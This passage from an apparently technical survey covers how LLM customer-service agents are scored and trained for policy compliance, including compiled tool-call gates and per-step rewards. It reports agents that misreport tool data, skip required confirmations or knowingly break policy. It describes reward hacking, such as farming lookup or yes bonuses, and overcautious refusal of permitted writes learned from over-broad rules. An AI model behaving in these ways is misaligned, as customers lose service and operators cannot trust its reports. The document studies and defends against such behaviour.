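Defining procedure more broadly raises the count further. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) faults an airline agent for not rereading the records to confirm that a cancellation had worked, even though the agent earned a reward of 1. Rereading them is sensible, but the expectation comes from a plan that the evaluation tool predicted. Penalizing every departure from such a plan would enforce more than the operator's policy.

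### Success rates corrected for procedure

Cao and colleagues take the broadest view in what they call procedure-aware evaluation. A judge built on GPT-5 reads the policy, the task's answer key and the whole transcript. It then gives a 0 or 1 on each of six questions:

- Did the agent's actions comply with the policy?
- Did it describe the policy accurately?
- Did it do what it said it had done or would do?
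- Did it report data from its tools accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

The corrected success is the product of the original reward and all six scores, so one fault reduces it to 0.

| Agent | Retail, original | Retail, corrected | Airline, original | Airline, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
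| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

In retail, the correction moves Mistral-Large-3 from above Kimi-K2-Thinking in the ranking to below it. Consistency falls more than average success does. GPT-5's retail pass^4, for example, drops from 58 to 24 percent.

These measures also count faults that may be poor service without breaking any rule, such as ignoring a customer's preference or leaving a question unanswered. False statements may count as violations, because the airline policy quoted in *Willful Disobedience* forbids information that comes from neither the user nor the tools. False statements also explain much of the difference between models. Among the airline successes that the judge flagged, misreported data appeared in 27 of 63 for Mistral-Large-3 but only 2 of 32 for GPT-5. GPT-5's most common fault was an action or decision against the policy, which appeared in 13 of the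 32.

The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge flagged and confirmed violations in 124, so few of the flags were false. This review can't measure how many violations the judge missed.

Benchmark designers have been slow to include such measurements in their scores. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) has language models build working agents for a simulated business client. In the airline task, the client wants an agent that never breaks airline policy. The benchmark records a judge's score for policy compliance but gives it zero weight. Only the final database and the required information count, as in τ²-bench, which keeps the scores comparable. A model could therefore build an agent that never asks for confirmation and still get full marks.

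### When a separate compliance signal adds information

Suppose a trainer keeps only successful rollouts as training examples. Also requiring that they contain no violation removes nothing if success already implies compliance. Yu states that a compliance verdict is most informative only if success does not already imply compliance.

The number of successes the extra requirement would remove depends heavily on the agent. In the airline domain, it would remove 1 of Yu's 152 gated successes and 17 of Gemma's 98 ungated successes, or about one in six. In retail, it would remove more than one in five of Gemma's ungated successes. A trainer can find out how many it would remove by running the checker on the starting agent's passing runs before training.

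Some violations that a final-state check appears to miss may be errors by the policy checker. Yu reports that the checker flagged 71 of 570 successful training runs in AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. In 26 of the 71, the checker had refused the write that the user requested. Removing those 26 runs would have deprived the agent of correct examples without teaching it anything about compliance.

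The condition applies to successful runs. Among failed runs, a compliance signal can add information even when every success is compliant. Suppose four rollouts of a task fail, two because the agent makes a forbidden write and two because it makes no write when it should have changed a flight. A final-state reward gives all four 0, so their advantages are also 0. A penalty for forbidden writes would discourage them, though it would also make doing nothing score higher by comparison.

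## How is a written policy turned into code that checks each tool call?

To penalize forbidden writes, a trainer needs a program that recognizes them. The operator policy is written in prose, and a single sentence may contain several conditions, an exception and a step that has to come first. For each clause, whoever builds the checker has to decide which tools the clause governs and which recorded facts determine whether a call complies.

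### One clause as a rule

The gate that Yu and colleagues tested relies on a compiler called NOMOS. The compiler turns the airline's cancellation clause, which permits cancellation on four grounds, into a rule with five fields.

| Field | Content for the cancellation clause |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AIR-AUTO-FBD-04 |
| Type | Forbidden |
| Guarded tools | cancel_reservation |
| Predicate | cancellation_ineligible, which is true when no permitted ground holds |
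| Clause | The policy sentence, copied word for word |

Each rule has a predicate, which is a named condition that a program can test. A forbidden rule blocks a tool call while its predicate is true, and a precondition rule blocks the call until its predicate is true. The cancellation clause lists the grounds on which the agent may cancel, so the compiler reverses it and blocks a cancellation when none of them holds. The clause that requires the customer's explicit yes becomes the precondition user_confirmed, which applies to all six airline write tools.

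When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call, but a forbidden rule lets it through. If the agent accepts the customer's stated booking date without opening the reservation, a forbidden rule on eligibility has no recorded date to check. Catching this requires a second rule, a precondition that the agent has looked up the reservation. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules include such a precondition, but their ten compiled airline rules do not.

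### Which facts a rule may read

NOMOS keeps a store of facts for each conversation and adds to it only from the fields of tool results and the customer's messages. It excludes the agent's statements because an agent could otherwise satisfy the confirmation rule by writing that the customer had approved the change, either by mistake or by following instructions planted in a document. Training with a reward that accepted such statements would also make them more frequent, since they would be the easiest way to pass the check.

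Tool results supply booking dates, cabin classes and order statuses. The customer's messages supply what no database contains, such as consent and the reason for cancelling. Customers can be wrong or lie, so a rule should take a fact from the record when the record contains it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses both sources. Its airline rules parse the customer's stated reason for cancelling, and its retail rules track the state of each order.

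Other gates read the database directly. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) checks each airline write against the current database, and *LEANGUARD* takes a snapshot before every decision. Such a gate can stop an ineligible cancellation even if the agent has looked nothing up. But if the cancellation happens to be allowed, the database alone doesn't show that the agent guessed. *LEANGUARD* therefore also keeps the conversation history and requires the agent to have read a record before changing it.

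### How NOMOS compiles a policy

The compiler works in four passes, and only the second uses a language model.

1. **Parse.** A program splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It can only complete the phrase "block when", using a condition from a fixed list, and a program then derives the rule's type. When Yu and colleagues let the model write rules freely, some came out inverted and blocked the permitted case. The model reads the policy five times, because its output varies between readings.
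3. **Resolve.** A program checks whether each candidate could work with the tools that exist, and repairs or rejects those that couldn't. It then merges duplicates and drops rules that a majority of the five readings didn't produce.
4. **Materialize.** A program writes out the remaining rules with their source sentences and a log of every repair and rejection.

The manual work is in building the list of conditions, which contains 34 predicates for the airline, retail and telecom domains. Each predicate has a hand-written program that evaluates it. Two tables record which tools can satisfy each predicate and which tool arguments the predicate reads. The third pass needs only these tables and the tool descriptions, so it takes milliseconds.

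| What happened to the candidates | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule blocked a tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Rule demanded confirmation before a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Predicate read an argument that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain could satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| Rule covered all tools and couldn't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Too few of the five readings agreed | 3 | 1 |
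| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |
| **Candidates** | **79** | **53** |

The columns add up to more than the totals because the compiler repaired five candidates in each domain, and those continued to the vote.

The first row contains the most damaging defect. The retail policy tells the agent to first authenticate the customer by email address or by name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. The compiler repaired the rule by removing those two tools from the guarded set.

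Only 10 of 79 airline candidates and 5 of 53 retail candidates became enforced rules, but most of the others were duplicates from the repeated readings. Structural defects affected 29 airline candidates (37 percent) and 7 retail candidates (13 percent). Defects at these rates can make a rule set unusable. When Yu and colleagues compiled a separate pool of candidates with all checks off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked as intended.

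A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. Of its 91 airline candidates, six read arguments that their tools don't take. It also produced a rule that required authentication before a call to any of the 14 airline tools, although the airline domain has no authentication tool.

These checks test whether a rule can function, not whether it matches the policy. For example, the compiled rule against modifying basic economy flights passes every check, but it also blocks permitted cabin upgrades because the tool it applies to handles both kinds of change.

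### Violations with the gate running

Yu and colleagues used their hand-written rules to count violations in Gemma's runs with and without the gate, because a count based on the enforced rules would be near zero by construction.

| Domain | Write calls without gate | Violations | Write calls with gate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | 116 | 3 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | 582 | 40 (6.9%) |

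The airline baseline is 36.8 percent if one customer confirmation may cover several announced changes. In retail, the agent made nearly as many writes with the gate as without it, and task success hardly changed, going from 52.4 to 50.2 percent. On airline tasks, the gate blocked 226 attempts, and the agent made a third as many writes as it did without the gate. Its pass^1 rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent, and its pass^5 rose from 20 to 32 percent.

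An agent that never writes would pass about 48 percent of the airline tasks, so the gain in airline success needs careful interpretation. A second model, Llama-3.3-70B, went from 22.8 to 46.8 percent under the same rules while making only 28 writes in 250 conversations. For Llama at least, the gate must have helped mainly by preventing forbidden changes, and the success rate is little evidence that the agent could still complete permitted ones.

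Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 break one of two policy clauses missing from the compiled rules, one on where a refund may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. The hand-written rules also lacked these clauses until an audit of 160 writes across both domains exposed the gap. Adding the two rules raised the measured retail violation rate with the gate from 3.3 to 6.9 percent. A low violation rate therefore shows compliance only with the encoded clauses.

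### Testing guard code on generated examples

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a guard for each tool, which is ordinary program code that checks calls to that tool. The model first finds the policy passages that apply to the tool. It then writes example requests that comply with them, such as cancelling an economy reservation 18 hours after booking, and requests that violate them, such as cancelling an uninsured one 36 hours after booking. These become automatic tests, and the model rewrites the guard until the guard passes them all or the attempts run out.

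This method can express any rule that can be written as code, without a fixed list of predicates. However, it provides assurance only for what the tests check. If the model misreads a clause, it can repeat the error in both the guard and the tests, and the guard will pass.

The researchers wrote 61 tests by hand to measure the result independently. The best guards passed 82 percent on average when a person had matched the policy passages to tools, and 75 percent when a model had done so. The best model for the matching step found only 77 percent of the relevant passages. Missing passages matter more than irrelevant ones, because an expert can delete an irrelevant passage more easily than find a missing one.

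Tests of permitted calls failed at a higher rate than tests of forbidden calls. Zwerdling and colleagues attribute this to invented code that stopped guards from running to completion. The published version of the method, ToolGuard, halved GPT 5.4's success on permitted airline changes in Kang and colleagues' tests. Guards that fail on permitted calls could partly explain that drop.

### Proving that the code meets a contract

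*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical proof. A language model writes the policy function and a contract that specifies what must be true before and after the function runs. For the cancellation clause, the contract might require the function to deny the cancellation whenever none of the permitted grounds applies. A program verifier, Nagini, then tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every possible input. If the proof fails, the model receives the verifier's error and tries again.

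The proof covers inputs that no test author thought of. But a model wrote the contract too, so a person still has to confirm that the contract matches the policy. At run time, another model call extracts the function's arguments from the conversation and other agent data. If that call misreads the booking date, even a proved function returns the wrong verdict. The call also makes each check slower and less repeatable, which matters when training requires checks on thousands of rollouts. NOMOS makes no model call and takes about three microseconds per decision.

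The experiments don't isolate the value of the proof, because when components were added one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before the proof step was added. They cover attacks on agents and access to restricted data, and include no airline or retail tasks.

### Checking rules in Lean

*LEANGUARD* uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Its 14 airline rules take up 288 lines. The rules can refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent has read this reservation. The gate denies a call if any fact it needs is missing or malformed.

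The proof shows that the program that evaluates the rules returns the verdict their formal definition requires for every possible history. It does not cover the translation from prose into rules, so people reviewed and corrected the drafted rules by hand. Two of the finished rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, and these alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that the gate stopped. The proof also does not cover customer consent, because a separate model decides whether the customer has confirmed a change.

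No call that the rules forbid was executed in these runs. Across five models and three domains, task success was 72.7 percent without the gate and 70.9 percent when the gate explained its denials, a difference that was not statistically significant. In retail, task success fell by 7.9 percentage points. When the gate reported only that a call had not run, overall success was 68.9 percent, so telling the agent which rule it broke recovers part of the loss.

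### Writing policies in Cedar

Cedar is an authorization language from Amazon Web Services that people can read without much programming experience. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) have one model write Cedar rules and another criticize how well they match the source text. Cedar's tools check the syntax and look for rules that conflict or have no effect. The finished rules run without a model. But Cedar evaluates each request separately, so rules about the order of actions need a record that another program maintains.

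Mondl and colleagues replayed stored runs of a medical-records agent against checks compiled from an 88-rule policy. Across three versions of the tools, the checks would have blocked 253 of the 259 runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to write to the records. They treat high block rates as a sign of broad coverage, since an earlier hand-coded version enforced only 23 of the 88 rules. Many blocks may be correct, because the checks that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing. But they didn't measure whether an agent could still do its job under these checks. If a trainer used the checks as a penalty, nearly every run with a write would lose reward at first, and the easiest way for the agent to avoid the penalty would be to stop writing to the records.

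### From gate to reward

To score a finished rollout, a trainer replays it through the gate's rules. For each tool call in turn, the program rebuilds the facts from the messages before that call, applies the rules, and counts a violation if the gate would have denied it. It must ignore later messages, or a lookup made after a cancellation would excuse the cancellation. Yu, who reuses the compiled rules to select training data, writes the resulting reward as

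r = u − λv

where u is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise, v is the number of calls the gate would deny, and λ is the violation penalty.

Mistakes do more harm in a reward than in a gate. When a gate wrongly blocks a call, the agent can ask the customer again or try something else, though it may still fail the task. In one of Yu and colleagues' airline runs, a booking failed on a formatting error, and the gate blocked the agent's retry because the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent then transferred the customer to a human. A wrong verdict in a reward changes the agent through training, so the effect persists in conversations where no gate is running.

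The over-broad basic economy rule shows how. Suppose a customer asks for a permitted cabin upgrade and the reward subtracts 1 for each denied call. Four rollouts then receive these rewards and group-relative advantages:

| Conduct | Reward, correct rule | Advantage | Reward, over-broad rule | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades correctly (each of two) | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | +0.58 |
| Wrongly denies the upgrade | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | +0.58 |
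| Upgrades to the wrong cabin | 0 | −1.00 | −1 | −1.73 |

With the over-broad rule, training reinforces the wrongful denial and the correct upgrade equally. A larger penalty would make the denial score higher than the upgrade. A missing rule causes the opposite error. For example, the compiled retail rules don't penalize an agent for sending a refund to the wrong card, so the reward has to rely on the final-state check to catch it.

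Denying a call when data is missing is a sensible default for a gate but a poor one for a reward. Of the calls that *LEANGUARD* stopped, 72 involved a fault in how its software handled price precision, and a reward based on those denials would have penalized the agent. Trainers can avoid this by having the checker report its errors separately and excluding the affected rollouts from the update.

It also helps to distinguish a rule the agent followed from one that never applied. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), which checks whether coding agents follow the rules of software projects, marks a rule "inapplicable" when an agent's work never triggers it. In customer service, this would keep an agent that does nothing from earning credit for following every rule about changing data.

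If the gate also runs during training, the trainer needs a record of blocked calls. Yu and colleagues record refused attempts only in a log separate from the transcript. *PolicyGuard* (2026) removes the agent's blocked turn from the conversation, whereas ToolGuard leaves a visible error. A penalty computed from a transcript without the blocked calls would be close to zero no matter how often the agent tried to break the rules.

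### Replaying successful runs before training

Before training, a trainer can find many wrong refusals by taking successful runs that the starting agent made without the checker and replaying them through it. Those runs ended in the right state, so most of their writes should be legitimate, and a rule that refuses many of them is worth checking for errors.

Yu and colleagues replay successful runs against each pair of rule and tool, and flag a pair if the rule blocks at least 90 percent of the tool's calls. In the telecom domain, the policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue, which is when a request is appropriate. The rule passed all the structural checks, but in the replay it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also guarded the tool that resumes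 a suspended phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls, so the right repair was to detach the rule from the payment tool and keep it on the line-resumption tool.

The 90 percent threshold finds rules that defeat their own purpose, but it can miss rules that are too broad. For example, it did not flag the basic economy rule, which wrongly refused cabin upgrades. Across all the airline rules, the replay refused 31 of 43 calls to the flight-change tool, mostly because the agent had made a second write on a single confirmation. Yu's later check, which is stricter and better suited to a reward, looks for any case where the checker refuses a write that the user requested and the task requires.

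When applied to the tests in AgentDojo, this check showed that the rules refused legitimate writes in five tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the recipient's account number appears only in the bill. The rule accepts only accounts that the user has named or paid before, so it refuses the payment. Yu trained with the rules unchanged, and the trained agent largely stopped sending payments in new tasks as well.

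Someone still has to read the refusals, because audits found real violations even in passing runs. The gold write calls, which the task's author listed as correct, help sort the refusals. If the checker refuses one of these calls over eligibility rather than a skipped step, either the rule or the answer key is wrong.

Replay can't assess a tool that the agent never used in a successful run. The agent issued no compensation certificates in the successful airline runs, so Yu and colleagues had no evidence about the confirmation rule for that tool. A trainer can fill such gaps with runs from a stronger agent or with hand-written conversations. Replaying good runs also can't reveal a missing rule. To find one, the trainer needs known violations or a second, independently written set of rules.

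Independence is hard to achieve. In one replay, Yu and colleagues' hand-written airline rules agreed with all 228 refusals that the compiled rules made. But both sets contained the same over-broad basic economy rule, so they agreed on its mistakes too.

### Clauses that resist compilation

Rules about what the agent says, such as a ban on offering unrequested compensation or inventing a cancellation window, are the clearest example of what tool-call checks miss. Neither NOMOS nor *LEANGUARD* covers such rules. A policy may also mix a checkable requirement with an uncheckable one. For example, Yu and colleagues' checker tests whether the customer said yes before a write, but not whether the agent had first listed the details of the change.

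Other clauses depend on facts that exist only in the conversation. A program can check three of the four grounds for cancellation against the record. The fourth depends on whether the insurance covers the customer's reason, and customers describe their reasons in their own words. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules don't check the reason, so they can count a cancellation as compliant when the insurance doesn't cover the reason given. A program could match keywords, but this is unreliable when customers rephrase. It could also ask a model to classify the reason, but then the checker would no longer be purely a program.

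A check on the agent's calls doesn't cover required actions that the customer has to take. In telecom tasks, for example, the customer may have to change a setting on the phone. Optional guidance is also difficult to check, because an agent can depart from it without breaking a rule. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* compiled all 823 mandatory rules in its scope but deliberately wrote no checkers for the 166 optional ones that used "should".

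Finally, a per-call check can't detect a call that the agent should have made but didn't. For example, if a customer has already flown part of a trip, the airline policy forbids the agent to cancel it and requires a transfer to a human. The compiled rule blocks the cancellation. But if the agent refuses to cancel and then ends the conversation without transferring the customer, it violates the policy and there is no call for the rule to block.

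## Should lookups and customer confirmation earn reward of their own?

The airline policy requires the agent to look up a customer's eligibility and get an explicit "yes" before a write, but a final-state reward doesn't depend on whether the agent did either. Some designers therefore add per-step rewards, which reward or penalize a single turn or tool call.

Agents often skip required lookups. On airline tasks that call for a change, *PolicyGuard* found that the share of executed writes without a required lookup ranged from 14.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 33.8 percent for GPT 5.4. Guidance at run time only partly fixes this. When Kang and colleagues led the agent through the workflow step by step, the share of such writes in passing runs fell from 25.4 to 15.6 percent on airline tasks and from 47.6 to 34.7 percent on retail tasks.

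Skipped lookups also lead to forbidden writes. *The Agent Knew* (2026) found that open-weight agents on τ²-bench break the policy when they haven't checked whether an action is allowed, and rarely after learning that it is forbidden. If so, an agent that learns to check first should break the policy less often. Checking would not prevent every violation, because the same study tested its methods on 60 cases in which frontier agents took actions they knew the policy forbade.

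### A reward for every turn

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua and colleagues report the most detailed test of per-step rewards in this setting. They trained two models, Qwen3.5-4B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the original τ-bench airline tasks, then ran each model four times on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. The τ²-bench tasks are a revision of the original ones, so some test tasks may closely resemble training tasks, although the researchers describe the two sets as non-overlapping.

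Their first design gave every turn a reward according to its type:

| Turn | First reward | Change after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that exactly matches one in the answer key | 1.0 | None |
| Right tool, partly right arguments | 0.5 to 0.99 | None |
| Any other read call | 0.3 | Lowered to 0 |
| Any other write call | 0.1 | Lowered to −0.1 |
| Message to the customer | 0 | None reported |
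| Call that returns an error | −0.1 | None |
| Duplicate call | −0.2 | None reported |

A request for confirmation is a message, so it earned no reward in either version. The experiment therefore tests rewards for lookups but not for confirmation.

Training with the first design made both models worse. The smaller model's pass rate fell from 63.8 to 57.3 percent and the larger one's from 58.0 to 54.0 percent. To find out why, Modecrua and colleagues compared how often each type of turn appeared in passing and failing rollouts, 5,952 in all. Read calls were about equally common in both, at 50.1 and 50.0 percent. Writes outside the answer key were rare, but more common in failing rollouts (2.6 percent) than in passing ones (1.0 percent). The researchers therefore stopped rewarding reads and began penalizing those writes.

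The rows of the comparison may not all measure the same thing, because some add up to 100 and others don't. The paper also states that 98.5 percent of the writes outside the answer key occurred in failing rollouts, which is hard to reconcile with the figures of 2.6 and 1.0 percent.

Even if the figures are right, they don't show that lookups are useless. An agent that skips a required lookup still passes if the database ends up correct, so the lookup can seem unrelated to success. The read category also combines reservation lookups with flight searches, a list of airports and a calculator. A trainer who cares about procedure could repeat the analysis with a stricter label, such as success without a policy violation, and count only the lookups the policy requires.

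### How a small bonus becomes suppression

The training method compares rollouts turn by turn. It compares the reward for each turn with the rewards that other rollouts of the same task earned at the same position, which gives a step advantage. It then computes:

advantage of a turn = step advantages from that turn to the end + outcome advantage of the whole rollout

A bonus that almost every rollout receives has almost no effect. If all four rollouts of a task read the reservation at the third turn, each earns 0.3, the average is 0.3, and the step advantage is 0. In practice, read calls had an average step advantage of only +0.05.

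In a failing rollout, the outcome advantage was about −0.87. Adding the two figures gives −0.82, while the researchers report a combined advantage of −0.65 for read calls in their table. Both values are negative, so training makes the lookup less likely, although the designer meant to encourage it.

This suppression comes from the outcome advantage, which applies to every turn. Without the bonus, the same lookup would receive the full −0.87. The bonus was too small to change the sign.

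Modecrua and colleagues' larger model reached 54 percent under the first per-step rewards and 68 percent when only the outcome earned reward, but this 14-point gap is weak evidence against rewarding lookups. They attribute 70 percent of the gap to a lower learning rate (which makes each update to the model smaller), only 5 percent to advantages that point the wrong way, and the remaining 25 percent to diluted training. With the outcome-only reward, 86.4 percent of the effective training signal went to turns where rollouts differed over a call in the answer key. With per-step rewards, such turns received 47.5 percent, and other reads and writes received 26.5 percent.

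The researchers also changed how they combined the rewards. They discounted the outcome reward by 10 percent per turn, so that it counts less on early turns such as lookups, and multiplied the separate outcome advantage by 0.3. When they replayed the stored rollouts with these changes, no type of turn had an advantage in the wrong direction. But when they trained the larger model this way without recalibrating the rewards, it scored 56.5 percent, still below the untrained model.

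### What the calibrated rewards achieved

| Model | Untrained | Outcome only | First per-step rewards | Calibrated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 64.6% | 57.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.0% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 69.5% |

The larger model gained 11.5 points, 10 of them with the outcome-only reward. Calibrated per-step rewards added the other 1.5 points, and they added 2.1 points for the smaller model. In an evaluation of 200 conversations, those gains are a difference of three or four conversations, which could easily be due to chance.

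Some of the reported figures also disagree. The smaller model's final result is 66.7 percent in the main comparison, 68.0 percent in the table of reward versions and 69.3 percent in a comparison of domains. Results for one version are reported as a range of 59.1 to 66.7 percent, so the 66.7 percent may be the best of several checkpoints. The outcome-only run's learning rate is three times that of the run with per-step rewards in the text, but only a third higher in the smaller model's table, though these may be different runs.

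The reward leaves out customer confirmation, as one of the paper's examples shows. A customer flatters the agent while asking it to cancel two reservations and change a third. The untrained model takes 56 turns and fails, while the trained model takes 28 and passes. In the excerpt, the trained agent opens the customer's profile and three reservations, then cancels one immediately after the last lookup. It apparently doesn't list the details or ask for a yes between reading the record and cancelling. The researchers count removing redundant confirmation steps as an improvement, but the policy requires a confirmation before this cancellation.

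### What counts as the customer's yes

To reward or penalize confirmation, a checker needs a definition of it that draws on the conversation, because a booking call is identical whether or not the customer agreed to it. *PolicyGuard* shows this with a language model that approves or blocks each write. When the researchers removed the conversation from the model's input, the agent completed none of 104 attempts at tasks that required a change, compared with 26 percent when the conversation was included.

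The loosest definition of confirmation accepts a yes anywhere in the customer's earlier messages. The airline rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* work this way and don't tie the yes to the latest turn or to a particular reservation. An agent trained against such a rule could open every conversation with "May I make any changes needed to help you today?" and never ask again. According to *PolicyGuard*, these rules also detect the yes by searching for listed keywords, which fails when customers rephrase. A list might miss "that works for me" or accept "yes, but keep the Friday flight".

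Yu and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which each write uses up the customer's confirmation. If the agent announces a flight change and an extra bag together, the customer says yes, and the agent makes both changes, the second one counts as a violation. Under the batch reading, one yes covers everything the agent announced. The choice makes a large difference to the share of writes that break an encoded policy clause:

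| Agent without a gate | Separate yes for each write | One yes for the announced batch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, airline | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B, retail | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, airline | 86.9% | 80.9% |

Under the batch reading, which lets one customer confirmation cover several writes, about 104 of Gemma's 234 violations on airline tasks disappear. Llama's violation rate hardly changes, so most of its violations have little to do with shared confirmations.

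Both readings are defensible, because Barres and colleagues' clause refers to "any actions" and "the action details", which could describe a single change or several. Yu and colleagues showed a language-model judge 109 tool calls, all from passing runs, that their rules would have refused. The judge rated 57 of them permissible, and 48 of those disagreements with the rules were over confirmation.

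An operator should decide before training whether one confirmation can cover several changes, because the agent will learn whichever reading the reward enforces. Under the strict reading, a customer who wants four changes has to say yes four times. Under the batch reading, the agent can make all four after a single yes, which is convenient if the customer understood them all but harmful if they didn't.

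Yu and colleagues require a new confirmation after a write call fails, because an agent that keeps retrying could drift from what the customer approved. A reward could instead require one only if the retry changes the reservation, flights or price the customer approved. That would still catch drift without penalizing an agent for correcting the format of a date.

### Whether the agent listed the details first

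The policy requires the agent to list the details before the customer says yes, so that the customer knows what they are agreeing to. Yu and colleagues leave this requirement out of their checker because they think a program can't check it. In an audit of 160 writes, the requirement accounted for 19 of the 77 disagreements between the checker and a judge. Another 24 concerned whether one yes can cover a batch.

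A program can check part of this by searching the agent's last message before the customer's yes for the arguments of the write call, such as the reservation number, the new flight numbers and the payment method. This requires reading the agent's messages, which the NOMOS gate excludes as a source of facts. The exclusion makes sense for a claim that the customer agreed, but the agent's messages are the only evidence of whether it mentioned a flight number.

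An agent could still pass such a check while misstating the fare difference, or while listing the change among many other flights where the customer could easily miss it. The check could also fail a clear summary that gives a date as "next Tuesday". *PolicyGuard* uses a model to decide whether the customer confirmed after seeing a full summary, which handles rephrasing better but adds a model call and the model's own errors.

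### Scoring the order of calls

Rules about what must happen first can be written in a formal language and checked automatically. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, do this with linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A rule can require that one tool run before another, that several run in a given sequence, or that the agent call a tool exactly twice. A program then scores the finished sequence of calls without a judge:

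compliance = 1 − (total weight of broken rules / total weight of all rules)

The rules fall into six groups. Following the full sequence has a weight of 4. The order of particular pairs of calls and the number of calls each have a weight of 3. Choosing the right branch has a weight of 2, using arguments given in the prompt has 1.5, and getting every argument exactly right has 1. The low weight on exact arguments prevents one early arithmetic error from removing most of the score.

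The tasks involve no customers. The agent has to follow a written procedure with loops and branches, using tools that have names such as tool_a and perform simple arithmetic. Even in this setting, a correct answer is little evidence that the agent followed the procedure. Before any training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4 percent of runs but satisfied only 15.3 percent of the full-sequence rules.

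Elkoussy and Perez then used the score to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 examples with GRPO, running 16 rollouts per example. The reward was

r = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × e^(−d)

where the answer term is 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format. The distance d measures how far the agent's calls are from the reference sequence. A missing or extra call adds 1, and the right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5.

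| Test | Correct answers before | After | Compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained procedures with new numbers | 4.8% | 67.5% | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| Two procedures excluded from training | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Trained procedures with new tool names | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Full benchmark of longer tasks | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

The gains on new procedures and new tool names suggest that the model learned more than a fixed list of calls. On the full benchmark, the average number of calls also fell from 50.5 to 9.1, so the model stopped cycling through tools without making progress. But the comparison is only between the untrained and fully trained model, so it doesn't separate the effect of the ordering rules from that of the answer and distance rewards. It also covers only one small model.

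A trainer would have to adapt the rules for customer service. In AgentLTL, a rule that the agent must read a reservation before cancelling it is false if either call is missing, so an agent that correctly refuses to cancel would break it. The rule has to hold when the agent either makes no cancellation or reads the reservation first. It also has to match the reservation numbers, or an agent could satisfy the rule by reading one reservation and cancelling another. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* has a cancellation rule that requires a lookup of the same reservation.

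The distance reward is harder to adapt because it compares each run with a single correct sequence. An extra call in an otherwise perfect run lowers e^(−d) from 1 to 0.37 and the total reward by about 0.16, plus the weight of any rule on the number of calls. That discourages needless lookups, but the agent may need to open several reservations when a customer has forgotten their reservation number. In airline and retail service, the agent can also complete most required steps in any order before the write.

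### Three ways to attach the reward

Once a checker can recognize a required lookup and a valid yes from the customer, the trainer could add a bonus for every such step, add a bonus only when the step precedes a write that needs it, or subtract a penalty when a write lacks it. The table shows each option combined with the final-state reward. The bonuses are 0.1 for a lookup and 0.1 for a yes, and the penalty is 0.1 for each one missing.

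| Conduct | Final state only | Bonus for every step | Bonus only before a write | Penalty for a missing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The policy allows the cancellation** | | | | |
| Reads once, gets a yes, cancels | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Cancels without either step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Reads five times, gets five yeses, cancels | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Reads twelve times, never cancels | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
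| **The policy forbids the cancellation** | | | | |
| Reads, then denies | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denies without reading | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads, gets a yes, cancels anyway | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cancels without either step | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

A bonus for every lookup or confirmation is easy to exploit. An agent that looks up records twelve times and never helps the customer earns as much reward as one that handles a cancellation correctly. Asking the customer to confirm the same action five times earns even more reward, and a simulated customer may keep agreeing when a real one would hang up.

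Making the bonus smaller doesn't solve this when GRPO compares total rewards. Suppose all four rollouts cancel correctly, but one makes a needless lookup. Their rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the rollout with the extra lookup an advantage of +1.73. A bonus of 0.001 would give almost the same advantage. Once the agent reliably completes a task, even a tiny bonus for needless steps can dominate training on that task.

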